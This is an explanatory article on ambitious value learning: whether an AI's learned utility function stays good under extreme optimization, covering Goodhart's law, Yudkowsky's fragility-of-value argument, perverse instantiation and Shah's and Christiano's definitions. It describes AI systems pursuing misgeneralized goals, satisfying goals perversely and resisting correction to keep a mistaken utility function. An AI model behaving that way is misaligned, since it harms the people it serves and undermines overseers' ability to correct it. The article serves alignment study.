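# Must an AI's learned values stay good under extreme optimization? The success criterion for ambitious value learning

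## Utility functions, value learning and optimization pressure

Ambitious value learning is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI do what people want. In this proposal, an AI would gather data about people, infer from it a numerical score for how good each possible future would be for them, and then bring about the future with the highest score. Because such an AI could plan far better than people, it might create a better world for them than they could create themselves.

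An inferred ranking will contain mistakes, and an AI that searches hard for the top-ranked outcome may find one that is wrongly ranked there. Many researchers therefore judge the proposal by whether the outcome would stay good by human standards however hard the AI optimizes. Researchers disagree about whether any learned ranking could pass this test and whether it needs to. Much of the disagreement goes back to 2009, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that human value is fragile (roughly, that strong optimization for slightly wrong values would leave a future with little that people care about).

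### Utility functions

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order, because most choices involve risk. Suppose a traveler rates a week by the sea at 10, a week in the mountains at 6 and a week at home at 0, and can have either the mountains for certain or a coin toss between the sea and home. The toss has an expected utility of 5, which is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability. The mountains are worth 6, so a traveler who maximizes expected utility goes there. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes a utility maximizer as an agent that always makes the choice its utility function favors, given what it believes about the world.

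John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences meet four consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The theorem doesn't fix the function's zero point or unit, just as the same temperatures can be described in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A utility of 70 therefore means nothing until someone specifies what 0 and 100 stand for. Consistency also doesn't make an agent's aims good. Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that an AI could satisfy every condition and still kill everyone.

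The true utility function, U, ranks outcomes by how good they are for humans. The learned utility function, Û (read "U-hat"), is the AI's estimate of U.

One can dispute whether U exists, because people contradict themselves and so break the consistency conditions. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, answered this in the discussion under his 2018 essay *What is ambitious value learning?* He imagined ranking every course of action open to humanity and picking the best. Some utility function makes that course optimal, he argued, and that function can serve as U. A commenter objected that "best" relies on a standard nobody knows how to specify. Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively, and held that some best way of making the judgment exists in principle. Whether U exists matters somewhat less for some arguments about flawed utility functions, because Neth shows that some need only an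 ordering of outcomes and others need only agreement on which outcome is best.

### Learning a utility function from behavior

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores what an AI does, and the AI learns behavior that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, instead starts from recorded behavior and looks for the reward function that best explains it. An AI can then train on the recovered function, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains. Engineers have used the method to predict how vehicles will move and to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads. Its basic difficulty is that many different reward functions fit the same behavior, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also stresses. A driver who takes the long way home may enjoy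 the view, dread the motorway, or not know the shortcut. A helpful navigator would respond differently in each case, but the record of turns is the same in all three.

Much of this work aims at imitation, which at best matches the human demonstrator. Ambitious value learning, as Shah defines it, aims to capture what humans care about well enough that an AI can pursue it more capably than they do. In narrow value learning, the AI learns only what someone wants in a limited domain, such as arranging a meeting without annoying anyone, and nobody expects the result to hold in novel situations. Values learned for the ambitious goal must hold in novel situations, because an AI that outperforms people will reach situations that their recorded behavior doesn't cover.

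### Optimization pressure

Suppose a hospital wants to shorten its waiting times. A program generates candidate plans, a learned function Û scores them, and the managers adopt the plan with the top score. Optimization pressure is how strongly this process selects for a high score. Picking the best of 10 million plans applies far more pressure than picking the best of 10, even with the same scoring function.

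The effect of the extra pressure depends on the kind of error in the scores. Suppose first that the errors are random. The plans' true merits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, and the scorer adds a random error of the same typical size to each. The winner among 10 plans then scores about 2.2 units above average, and the winner among 10 million scores about 7.5. In both cases, half of that is merit and half is luck. The managers are more disappointed after the larger search, because the plan falls 3.75 units short of its score instead of 1.1. But the plan is also much better, so searching harder was worth it.

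Now suppose one plan in a million shortens the waiting list by striking patients off it. Û learned from past plans, none of which did this, and it scores such a plan above every honest one. A search over 10 candidates has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one of these plans. A search over 10 million will include about ten, with a chance of roughly 1 in 22,000 of including none, so the managers will almost certainly adopt one. Û's average error is tiny, but its uniform error, the largest gap between Û and U over all reachable outcomes, is enormous, and the wide search finds the outcomes where Û is that far off.

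Random errors in value estimates can do similar damage when some estimates are much noisier than others. Yudkowsky's article *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of five actions worth $10 each, whose estimated values are off by about $2, and five that lose $20 each, whose estimates are off by about $100. The errors average out to zero, yet an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten, because the highest estimate is usually one of the noisy ones. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It also affects a system that has no explicit list of options and improves one plan in small steps, always toward a higher score, because that system is still searching a large space and will drift toward overestimates.

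The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and is commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines a worse guide to useful work. The waiting-list case is an example of what researchers call extremal Goodhart, in which optimization reaches unusual outcomes where the measure and the target no longer agree.

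The law is a tendency, with exceptions. *Goodhart's Curse* states that nobody had yet convincingly set out when the curse applies, and describes a case, much like the static above, in which picking the highest score is still the best available policy. Later theorems have established some of these conditions.

### The robustness criterion

The test can now take a precise form. Let R be the reachable set, meaning all the outcomes that the AI is able to bring about, and let x̂ be the outcome in R with the highest Û. The robustness criterion requires that

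U(x̂) ≥ a, for every reachable set R, however large,

where a is the lowest true utility that counts as acceptable. The AI makes its choice by Û, and U judges the result. If several outcomes tie for the highest Û, the cautious reading judges the worst of them. If the AI is unsure what its actions will lead to, plans take the place of outcomes and expected utilities the place of utilities. Greater capability enters through R, since a stronger AI can bring about more things and overlooks fewer of them.

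In *Robustness to Scale* (2018), Scott Garrabrant recommends an informal version of the same check, which is to imagine what would happen if the quantity the AI optimizes were actually maximized. He allows that people may end up relying on systems that fail the check, provided they know this and avoid pushing those systems too far.

A closely related formulation lets the pressure rise smoothly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, begin with a probability for each state of the world and let an optimizer shift probability toward states that the AI values. In their main example an outcome x with starting probability p(x) ends up with a probability proportional to

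p(x) · exp(k · Û(x)),

where k is the optimizing power. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k grows, nearly all the probability gathers on the outcome with the highest Û.

They illustrate it with a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. Letting both trains run straight on is worth 0.9 to the humans, needlessly diverting one train is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and diverting both causes a crash worth 0. The AI's function gives the first three settings the same values but gives the crash 1.0. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the expected value to the humans is 0.5. The formula gives 0.49 at k = 1, so weak optimization for the wrong function does almost no harm here. The expected value falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50, where the crash is nearly certain.

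Cross and colleagues call an AI's function η-catastrophic (η is eta) if optimizing it eventually keeps the expected human value at or below a chosen level η, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization. This is a demanding definition of failure. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal companion essay, compares it to letting the humans steer which optimizer the AI uses. A function that isn't η-catastrophic can therefore still lead to disaster under some optimizers, in which case it would fail the robustness criterion, which requires an acceptable outcome every time.

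### What counts as acceptable

Everything so far has left the threshold a open, and writers on the subject fill it in differently. Three standards cover most of what they mean:

- Not a catastrophe: U(x̂) stays above the level of disasters such as human extinction or permanent subjugation.
- Good: U(x̂) is high enough that people would be glad of the outcome. At a minimum it should beat the status quo.
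- Close to the best possible: U(x̂) falls only slightly short of the highest U that any outcome in R attains.

An example from Neth shows how far the result of optimizing a proxy can be from the best outcome. A world contains happiness, x, and beauty, y, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimizer maximizes happiness alone and ends with a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty.

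Whether a utility of 4.25 is acceptable depends on what it is compared with. It is well short of the best feasible outcome. If the world began with 2 of each, for a total of 4, the optimizer has improved it slightly, but if it began with 3 of each, the optimizer has made it a good deal worse. In both cases the result is far from the worst possible world, which has a utility of zero. Neth therefore distinguishes the loss against the best feasible outcome from the loss against the status quo, which can be negative, meaning a gain, even when the first loss is large.

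The standards also differ in that the near-best one gets harder to meet as R grows. More outcomes come within reach, so the best possible outcome improves, while the level of a catastrophe stays the same. For example, an AI might give everyone a comfortable life, much like that of a prosperous country today, and keep things that way forever. Nobody would call that a catastrophe, and many people would call it good. But if vastly better futures were reachable, it would still forfeit most of the value the future could have held.

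Some results therefore sound more alarming than they are. *The reverse Goodhart problem* observes that maximizing a stand-in almost certainly raises true value less than maximizing true value would, which is close to a tautology. The separate claim that true value eventually declines does not hold for every pair of functions. Showing that a flawed Û misses the best outcome does not show that it leads to disaster. Conversely, an AI that reliably avoids disaster may do nothing else useful.

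Yudkowsky's *Omni Test* (2016) applies the no-catastrophe standard. It asks whether an AI would stay safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose, and it counts stopping to consult the user as a pass. This standard is sensible for many purposes, but an AI that always stopped to ask would meet it without coming close to what ambitious value learning promises, which is a world better than people could build unaided. Many disputes over the robustness criterion depend on which of these standards the parties have in mind, which they do not always make clear.

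### A wrong utility function, or an AI that pursues something else

The criterion assumes that the AI maximizes Û. An AI can also go wrong by pursuing some other goal, which is a different failure with different remedies. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) documents this failure in several deep learning systems, which learned an unwanted goal and pursued it competently even though their designers had specified the right one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a simple case from a video game. The designers wanted the agent to collect a coin and rewarded it only for that. During training, reaching the end of the level was strongly correlated with getting the coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, and it kept going there even when doing so no longer got it the coin.

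The reward in that game was sound. In the opposite case, the agent faithfully adopts a reward that leaves out something people value. Alignment researchers say that outer alignment fails when the specified objective is flawed, and that inner alignment fails when what the trained system does doesn't match that objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that real systems will suffer from both failures. It notes that even with a perfect objective, a model of limited size cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, a finite dataset misrepresents the world, and training stops before it finds the best model available.

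Value learning makes this distinction somewhat less clear, because Û is itself produced by training. Too little data about people can make Û wrong, and this counts as an error in Û even though it arose during learning rather than in anyone's specification. The distinction depends on where the error is once learning is over. If the AI maximizes Û, and Û ranks a bad outcome highest, the error is in Û, and Û fails the robustness criterion. If Û is sound but the AI pursues something else, as the agent in the game did, the criterion does not apply, and improving Û would not help.

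## The claim that human value is fragile, 2008 to 2014

When an AI does maximize Û, the damage depends on what Û gets wrong. Between 2008 and 2014, Yudkowsky and others argued that if Û leaves out just one thing people care about, and a powerful AI optimizes hard for everything else, the future may be worth almost nothing. They argued mostly from imagined cases, and it is not obvious how far their conclusion extends to a Û that includes everything people care about but gets the proportions slightly wrong.

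An early case came from Yudkowsky's dispute with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had proposed that a superintelligent AI learn what makes people happy from their faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky predicted that such an AI would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) quotes Hibbard's reply that an AI that powerful would recognize expressions better than any human and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a person.

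Hibbard was probably right about recognition. But an AI that can tell pictures of smiles from smiling people can still make the pictures if its utility function scores them highly. And if the AI maximizes the recognizer's output, accuracy on ordinary faces is not enough, because the AI will search among things nobody has ever seen for whatever scores highest.

### The argument of "Value is Fragile"

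Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues more generally that the future will not contain much of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. Those goals must also inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to criticize and improve their own morals.

Yudkowsky expects the objection that this view is parochial, and that a galaxy of creatures with goals nothing like ours might be wonderful. He would be glad of a future full of beings whose pleasures he couldn't understand. But he argues that wanting such a future is already a human value, and that anyone who hopes for it is relying on other human values, such as sentience, variety and freedom. An AI built to maximize the number of paperclips, his stock example of a powerful agent with a pointless goal, would share none of these values.

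Yudkowsky argues that human values do not arise in every mind. His example is boredom with endless repetition, which he thinks neither intelligence nor evolution guarantees. An efficient agent in an unfamiliar world explores for as long as it is likely to find something better than what it has, then spends the rest of its time on the best option it found. Humans keep wanting novelty for its own sake after that point, because evolution happened to make the desire unconditional. An AI could therefore explore very well without ever getting bored. Yudkowsky also argues that the AI would not notice and fill this gap in its utility function, because it would judge any change to its goals by the goals it already had.

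The next step in the argument is that a maximizer produces only what it values. In Yudkowsky's account, good things exist because some agent wanted them and brought them about, so a universe where nothing wants friendship will contain none. Taken literally, this is too strong, since nobody set out to make mountain scenery. It is more plausible for an agent that puts all the matter within its reach to some use, because that leaves little room for good things to arise by accident.

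Finally, Yudkowsky claims that value has several dimensions, and that some of them, though not necessarily all, are so important that losing just one of these would remove nearly all the worth of the future. He thinks such a loss would be permanent, because no remaining agent would want the lost value back.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that the essay asserts more than it demonstrates. He says the full defense rests on about three quarters of his earlier posts on the blog Overcoming Bias and would take more than a day to summarize. The essay's only support for the last step is three imagined minds.

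### Boredom, contact with reality, and experience

The first mind has nearly all of human value but lacks boredom. It finds the best experience it can and replays it forever, in every part of the universe it can reach.

Suppose a mind scores each day of a week separately and adds up the scores. A varied week with days worth 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 4 totals 49, while seven copies of the best day total 63. No varied week can beat seven copies of the best available day, because an average is never higher than the largest number in it. A human would score the copies lower for their sameness, but this mind would not.

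The second mind knows which feelings people most enjoy, but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something. It gives itself the feeling of having made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but does none of these things, because it wants only the feelings. Yudkowsky says the future would have been a good one if the mind had also wanted the feelings to be true.

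Yudkowsky describes a milder version of this choice in *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing, because they would be so much more fun. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them, and Stock seemed surprised.

The third mind, by contrast, values everything that people value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him somewhat.

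Readers will disagree about how much is lost in each future. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good might regard the first two as triumphs. Others might rank one superb afternoon repeated forever above the world as it is, though far below the best possible world. Hardly anyone would place much value on a universe in which nobody feels anything. Calling the third case a loss therefore requires the fewest philosophical commitments, but it is also the only case that may be impossible.

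### Phone numbers and mutated specifications

Yudkowsky (2013) later restated the claim in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He says that getting a goal system 90 percent right does not secure 90 percent of the value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not reach somebody 90 percent similar to him. He concludes that making an AI safe is more like clearing a threshold than like making a series of 10 percent improvements.

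He again uses boredom as his example. This time he imagines an alien species that shares almost all of human value and still gets bored, but much less than humans do. It spends most of its computing power replaying one peak experience with slightly different pixel colors.

*Complexity of value*, a later article on the alignment reference site Arbital, illustrates the claim by supposing that an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, or perhaps 170 words of English. The value an AI creates by following the definition falls rapidly as the definition changes. An AI with only 950 of the bytes may create none of the value, rather than 95 percent of it, for example because the missing 50 bytes specified that someone conscious must live the happy life.

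The LessWrong wiki's entry, also titled *Complexity of value*, makes the more cautious claim that losing a small part of the rules behind human values could lead to results that most people would consider unacceptable. This claim is compatible with a future that is unacceptable but still has considerable value.

The Arbital article distinguishes the fragility of value from its complexity, which is the claim that what people value is made up of many independent facts. It illustrates complexity with an AI learning what worthwhile happiness is, where each answer raises a question that the earlier answers did not settle. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more explanation a human in a perfect simulation. Its teachers object that relationships ought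 to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good.

A complex thing need not be fragile. Someone who loses 50 items from a shopping list of 1,000 still comes home with 95 percent of the shopping. Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (shorter conference version: *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*) argues mainly for complexity. It is aimed at people who propose one moral value as sufficient for an AI and overlook how much a phrase like "positive outcome" leaves unsaid. A reader can accept this argument and still doubt that getting 950 out of 1,000 bytes of human values right might be worth nothing.

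If human value is complex, nobody can write it down by hand, which is a reason to have an AI learn it from people. But learning may not be enough if value is also fragile. As the Arbital article points out, the data may never include the situations that would settle all 1,000 bytes, and leaving 50 of them ambiguous could be very bad.

The article also gives a reason to expect such gaps. Learning about facts generalizes well because it always relies on a few principles, such as preferring hypotheses that are simpler and fit the evidence. Human brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes could later work out general relativity. If no such principles lie behind value, an AI that handles many kinds of moral problems well may still fail on a new kind.

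### Genies and perverse instantiation

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) tested existing moral theories by imagining an unstoppable genie that would enforce them. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years, collect a consistent set of moral principles, and impose them on the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as its master says. The genie has "superpower", which means that it reaches its goals by methods nobody expected, and "literalness", which means that it follows the exact specification and has no common sense to fill the gaps.

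Suppose a powerful AI's principles require it to maximize pleasure, as neuroscientists define it. On one account, pleasure is a gloss that certain regions of the brain add to sensations. The AI could restructure human brains to add the maximum gloss to a single experience that is easy to provide, such as lying motionless on the ground. An AI that minimized human suffering would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly. Human desires are incoherent, and one person's often conflict with another's, so an AI that maximized the satisfaction of desires might rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend looking instead to theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions.

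Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the pattern "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies the criteria of its goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. For example, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers rule out interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Bostrom notes that the AI may well understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people smile, not to do what the programmers meant.

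Such stories combine two problems: people find it hard to specify what they want, and an AI may be indifferent to what they meant. In a well-known version, an AI programmed to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Sotala (2015) notes in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* that people have often used variations of this story to show that human values are more complex than they first seem.

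The genies are also better evidence for complexity than for fragility. They follow a moral theory that fits in a sentence, such as "maximize pleasure", which predictably leaves out most of what people care about. Ambitious value learning would infer Û from a lot of data, and that Û might be wrong in far subtler ways.

### Omissions and distortions

The three minds in *Value is Fragile* and the AI with 950 bytes each lack a whole component of human value. These cases make it plausible that leaving a component out entirely can be disastrous under strong optimization. They provide little evidence about a Û that contains every component with slightly wrong weights. Grace later pressed this objection.

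Boredom is a convenient example because it comes in degrees. Suppose the best possible experience is worth 100 the first time, and there is an endless supply of other new experiences worth 60 each. Humans deduct 100 for repetition, so repeating the best experience is worth nothing to them. An AI that has learned a deduction of 90 values the repeat at 10, and one that has learned a deduction of 50 values it at 50. Both AIs therefore prefer new experiences and create the varied future that humans would have chosen, even though the second underestimates human boredom by half.

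The AI changes its plan only if the learned deduction falls below 40. It then replays the best experience forever, and each further experience is worth 0 by human standards instead of 60. This matches Yudkowsky's aliens, who have a much lower setting for boredom than humans do.

A smaller error can also change the plan, but humans then lose less. Suppose humans deduct only 45, and so value a repeat at 55. An AI that deducts 39 values it at 61, prefers it to anything new, and fills the future with copies. Every later moment differs from the one humans would have picked, yet they lose only 5 points in every 60. The small error changed the plan because humans value the two plans almost equally, which is also why they lose little.

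This reassurance depends on what "small" means. In the example, the AI's score for every outcome is close to the human score. The Arbital article counts missing bytes, which are a poor guide to consequences. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, points out that putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes essentially one bit but produces the worst possible optimized outcome. For some well-behaved functions, though, a small change in the parameters moves the best outcome only a little. According to the note, a sizable fraction of the approximate values an AI might realistically have would probably lead to catastrophe under plausible amounts of optimization, and another sizable fraction to a good outcome.

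A caller who gets any digit of a phone number wrong reaches a stranger, but the effect of a wrong digit in a latitude depends on its position. With a latitude given to five decimal places, an error of one in the last digit puts a traveler about a meter off, while an error of one in the first digit puts them more than 1,000 kilometers off. Neither analogy is evidence about whether a learned utility function would be more like a phone number or a latitude.

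Some parts of value may be more like phone digits than others. Whether a machine is conscious, for example, could be a yes-or-no matter. A Û that was correct about the consciousness of every person and animal in its data might still classify as conscious some program that takes little compute to run. An AI looking for the happy minds that need the least compute would then run that program in enormous numbers. The uniform error would be huge even though the average error on the data would be close to zero.

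The argument also depends on the assumption of maximization. A planner without boredom that chose the best of ten ordinary human lives would choose a pleasant one, and the life would be varied because ordinary lives are. The planner would choose the endless loop only if the loop were among its options and it always took the one with the highest score. The loop would fill the universe only if the planner had the means to carry it out and nobody could intervene. Yudkowsky took maximization as a premise because he was writing about agents that maximize expected utility. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later restated the fragility claim, included extreme optimization in its wording. The three cases give no reason to think that a capable AI must be an expected utility maximizer.

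### Adding a wrong utility function to the right one

*On the fragility of values*, an early dissent on the forum LessWrong, agreed that values are fragile while people are defining them but argued that they are fairly robust afterward. Its toy model has a hundred valuable components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and true utility U equals the lowest of them, so none can make up for the lack of another. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI maximizes the lowest of the other 99 and doesn't raise autonomy above zero, so U is probably zero. The two definitions differ by only one component but rank outcomes very differently.

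In the same model, a distortion does much less harm. Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, each component rises by one for every unit spent on it, and the AI overrates autonomy by 10 percent. To keep its hundred scores equal, it spends about 0.91 units on autonomy and slightly more than 1 on each of the others. U is then about 0.91, compared with a best possible value of 1.

The post then takes a correctly specified U and adds a second utility function W, which can be as wrong as one likes provided that its values stay between 0 and 1. The AI maximizes the sum. Call the outcome it chooses x, and call the outcome that is best for humans x*. Since the AI preferred x,

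U(x) + W(x) ≥ U(x*) + W(x*).

W can differ by at most 1 between the two outcomes, so U(x) is at least U(x*) − 1. For example, suppose the best outcome has a U of 100 and a W of 0. The AI will prefer an outcome with a U of 99.2 and a W of 0.9, because U + W is then 100.1. It will never choose an outcome with a U of 98.9, because even the highest possible W brings the total only to 99.9. If one unit is a small difference on U's scale, the world will be good.

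The result depends on W's limit being small compared with what is at stake in U. Without such a limit, the AI can end up putting resources toward the wrong function instead of the right one. Suppose the AI divides 100 units of resources between human purposes and W's purposes, and that spending them all on human purposes would give a U of 100. The table shows the resulting U when a given amount of resources counts for half as much under W as under U, slightly more, twice as much, or ten times as much. In the middle column, each unit of resources adds as much as the one before. In the right-hand column, returns diminish because each function rises with the square root of the resources it receives.

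| Weight of W relative to U | U with constant returns | U with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 89 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 70 |
| 2 | 0 | 45 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

With constant returns, the AI puts all its resources into whichever purpose yields more per unit, so humans get nothing as soon as W yields 1 percent more. With diminishing returns, it divides the resources, and humans lose value gradually as W's weight grows. An AI that cared roughly equally about human values and something else could therefore produce either a future with no value for humans or one with 70 percent of the best possible value.

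jimrandomh (2011), in *Value Stability and Aggregation*, had a similar worry about plain sums, in which one faulty term can overpower all the others. The post's example is an AI that adds up everyone's happiness and subtracts their pain. It meets a utility monster, a creature from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, which gets so much happiness from eating people that the AI helps it to eat as many as possible.

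jimrandomh lists other errors besides omission. A utility function may also include a value that doesn't belong, or a term that grows far larger than anyone expected. Its estimates may be noisy, or the AI may face a situation on a scale its designers never considered. Letting each value veto a plan would prevent any one term from outweighing all the others, but the AI couldn't choose a plan when every option was objectionable and it had no time to ask a human.

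Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the happiness-adding AI was not faulty by its own standards and merely had different preferences from ours. Another commenter suggested discounting very large scores as a partial remedy, reasoning that a broken term is more likely than a sound one to produce them.

Commenters on *On the fragility of values* challenged both halves of its argument. One noted that things can be plentiful without anyone maximizing them, as carbon dioxide is in a modern economy. An AI that had never heard of autonomy might still produce some of it as a means to other ends. The reply was that such by-products are exceptions, since modern industry mass-produces only a few of all possible molecules.

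Another commenter thought that the sum of U and W proved little, because a system that optimizes for certain things will reliably optimize for them, and the hard part is building one that optimizes for what people want. This reply is largely right, because the sum already contains a complete and correct U, which nobody knows how to supply. The calculation is still useful to someone trying to learn U, since it shows that Û can be imperfect as long as its errors, for every outcome the AI could choose, are small compared with the differences in value that matter.

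A longer comment attributed the fragility to the method of instilling values rather than to the values themselves. Someone who hears a 12-digit phone number once and then tries to write it down will probably get it wrong, but would probably get it right by writing down each digit on hearing it and being able to ask for corrections. People get along in much the same way, understanding each other's values imperfectly and complaining often. On this view, value seems fragile mainly to those who plan to load all of it into an AI at once.

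However, correction works only while the AI accepts it. An AI that maximizes a mistaken Û has a reason to refuse, because pursuing a corrected function would produce outcomes that score lower on its current Û. The Arbital article therefore concludes that the AI's own preferences must include accepting correction.

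## How robustness became the test for ambitious value learning, 2015 to 2022

In Yudkowsky's cases of lost value, an AI determines the whole future based on what it has learned about people. Many useful AI systems would need to learn far less. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano drew this distinction in a 2015 Arbital article, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, by asking what it could mean for an AI to learn what someone wants and help them get it.

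Under the ambitious interpretation, the AI learns the person's preferences about the very long run. If the person died, it could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. It might spend months or years doing things the person would never have considered, because it expects them to serve what the person really wants. Under the narrow interpretation, the AI learns what the person is trying to do now, such as fix a software bug without introducing others. It may correct what the person would recognize as mistakes, but it doesn't otherwise depart from what they are trying to do.

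An ambitious learner needs answers to questions that people haven't settled, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, how large a population should be, and which unfamiliar kinds of creature matter. People often contradict themselves even on simple questions like these, and Christiano doubted that there is always a single thing that is "what I want". A narrow learner can leave most of these questions unanswered. Its plans resemble those people already make, so their past behavior is a fairly good guide, and it can ask them when something new comes up. An AI that must rebuild civilization has nobody to ask, so the values it has learned must already be right.

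Christiano himself raised the main objection to narrow learning. A sufficiently clever machine could make far better long-term plans than people can, and people will eventually want to use those plans, but correcting slips isn't enough to produce them.

He thought, though, that narrow learning would achieve more than it first appears to. People have some clear intermediate goals, such as keeping control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding the world better. An AI could pursue these with all its ingenuity and let its users decide later how to use the resources. It could also help people think about their values for a long time, and catch errors in their reasoning, without knowing what they will conclude. And people who get help with one short-term goal after another might carry out very sophisticated plans.

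Christiano acknowledged that the AI would need a robust concept of meaningful control. If an AI gathers resources as cleverly as it can, and its only limit is a learned test of whether people are still in charge, it may find a plan that people approve at every step without understanding any of it. Narrow learning therefore doesn't entirely avoid the problem of optimizing against a flawed concept. But control is a much smaller concept than the whole of human value, and people can still object.

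### Shah's definition

Shah gave ambitious value learning its standard definition in *Value Learning*, a sequence of essays he and other researchers wrote in 2018 and 2019. The first part is about the proposal, the second about whether a capable AI needs a utility function, and the third about narrow value learning.

Shah's opening essay, *What is ambitious value learning?*, presents the proposal as a solution to the specification problem, the problem of defining the behavior people would want from an AI. A solution can define that behavior without giving a practical way to produce it. In the same way, "Play the move that leads to the best result White can force" defines perfect chess, although no computer can search the whole game to find that move.

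The AI in Shah's model maximizes the expected value of an explicit utility function, which may depend on the whole course of events and not only on how they end. Shah adopted this model without defending it, to see where it led. He thought that people were unlikely to write down a good enough function, since even small errors can have bad results, but that machine learning might find the right one from data.

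He also assumed unlimited computing power and data. Researchers could place a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of how they got there, and watch what they did. These assumptions remove the practical worries that the AI will act on Û before it has finished learning, that Û will become invalid when circumstances change, and that the learning or planning will get stuck on a mediocre answer.

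These generous assumptions also make the test severe. A flawed Û may do no harm in a real planner, because the planner may never find the outcome that Û overrates, or an engineer may reject its plan. In Shah's model, the AI always finds the outcome with the highest Û, and nobody reviews its choice.

The criterion is also severe because ambitious value learning aims to do better than people. Outperforming people need not be a problem in itself. Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* (2019) points out that a supervisor can often judge behavior she couldn't perform, so an AI that learns from her judgments can surpass her. A coach who can't do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one. Problems arise in situations that no human has judged, where, as Shah notes, people haven't yet developed the criteria they would use. Nobody has had to decide, for example, whether a thousand copies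 of one person should get a thousand votes. Û will still score every such arrangement, and a perfect maximizer will act on the scores, so an ambitious learner has to meet the robustness criterion.

Shah sees the two kinds of learning as differing in degree. An AI that learns which food someone likes has a very small domain, while one that learns a person's life goals and helps achieve them has a large one. An AI that behaves well on every possible input would have to meet the goal of ambitious value learning.

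In the discussion under Shah's opening essay, a commenter objected that someone with different memories in a simulated life may become a different person with different values, so the choices they make across many simulations may not fit any one utility function. Shah replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed, whatever method the AI uses.

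The commenter then suggested learning in two stages. The AI would first learn how people want to work out their values, perhaps in a safe place with plenty of time to think and talk. It would then learn the full utility function only from lives that went that way. Shah thought this might work, but noted that it assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go. The commenter admitted to being almost certainly mistaken about that. Shah agreed that the inferred function would then be wrong, but said it might still be close enough for a great future.

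Shah conceded more broadly in the same discussion that missing the true utility function means only that the AI doesn't do the perfectly optimal thing, and that the result could be "only very slightly suboptimal". This remark and the essay's warning about small errors can both be true, despite the tension between them, because some small errors reverse an AI's priorities and others barely change them. Shah offered the mild case as a possibility, without arguing that the errors in a learned utility function would be harmless.

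### Why complete data would not be enough

Christiano had argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, which Shah included in the sequence, that even unlimited data would not necessarily make Û correct. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The "easy" problem is to work out from these, even approximately, what that person wants, and he considered it wide open.

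A model that predicts a weak chess player perfectly also predicts every blunder, and an AI that follows the model will blunder in the same places. To play better on the player's behalf, the AI must know which moves were mistakes. Improving the model's accuracy can't help, because its predictions are already perfect. In chess, the rules at least define winning. Christiano thought that simple assumptions about mistakes could also work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He concluded that for an AI that is supposed to surpass people, the model of human error is "the main affair".

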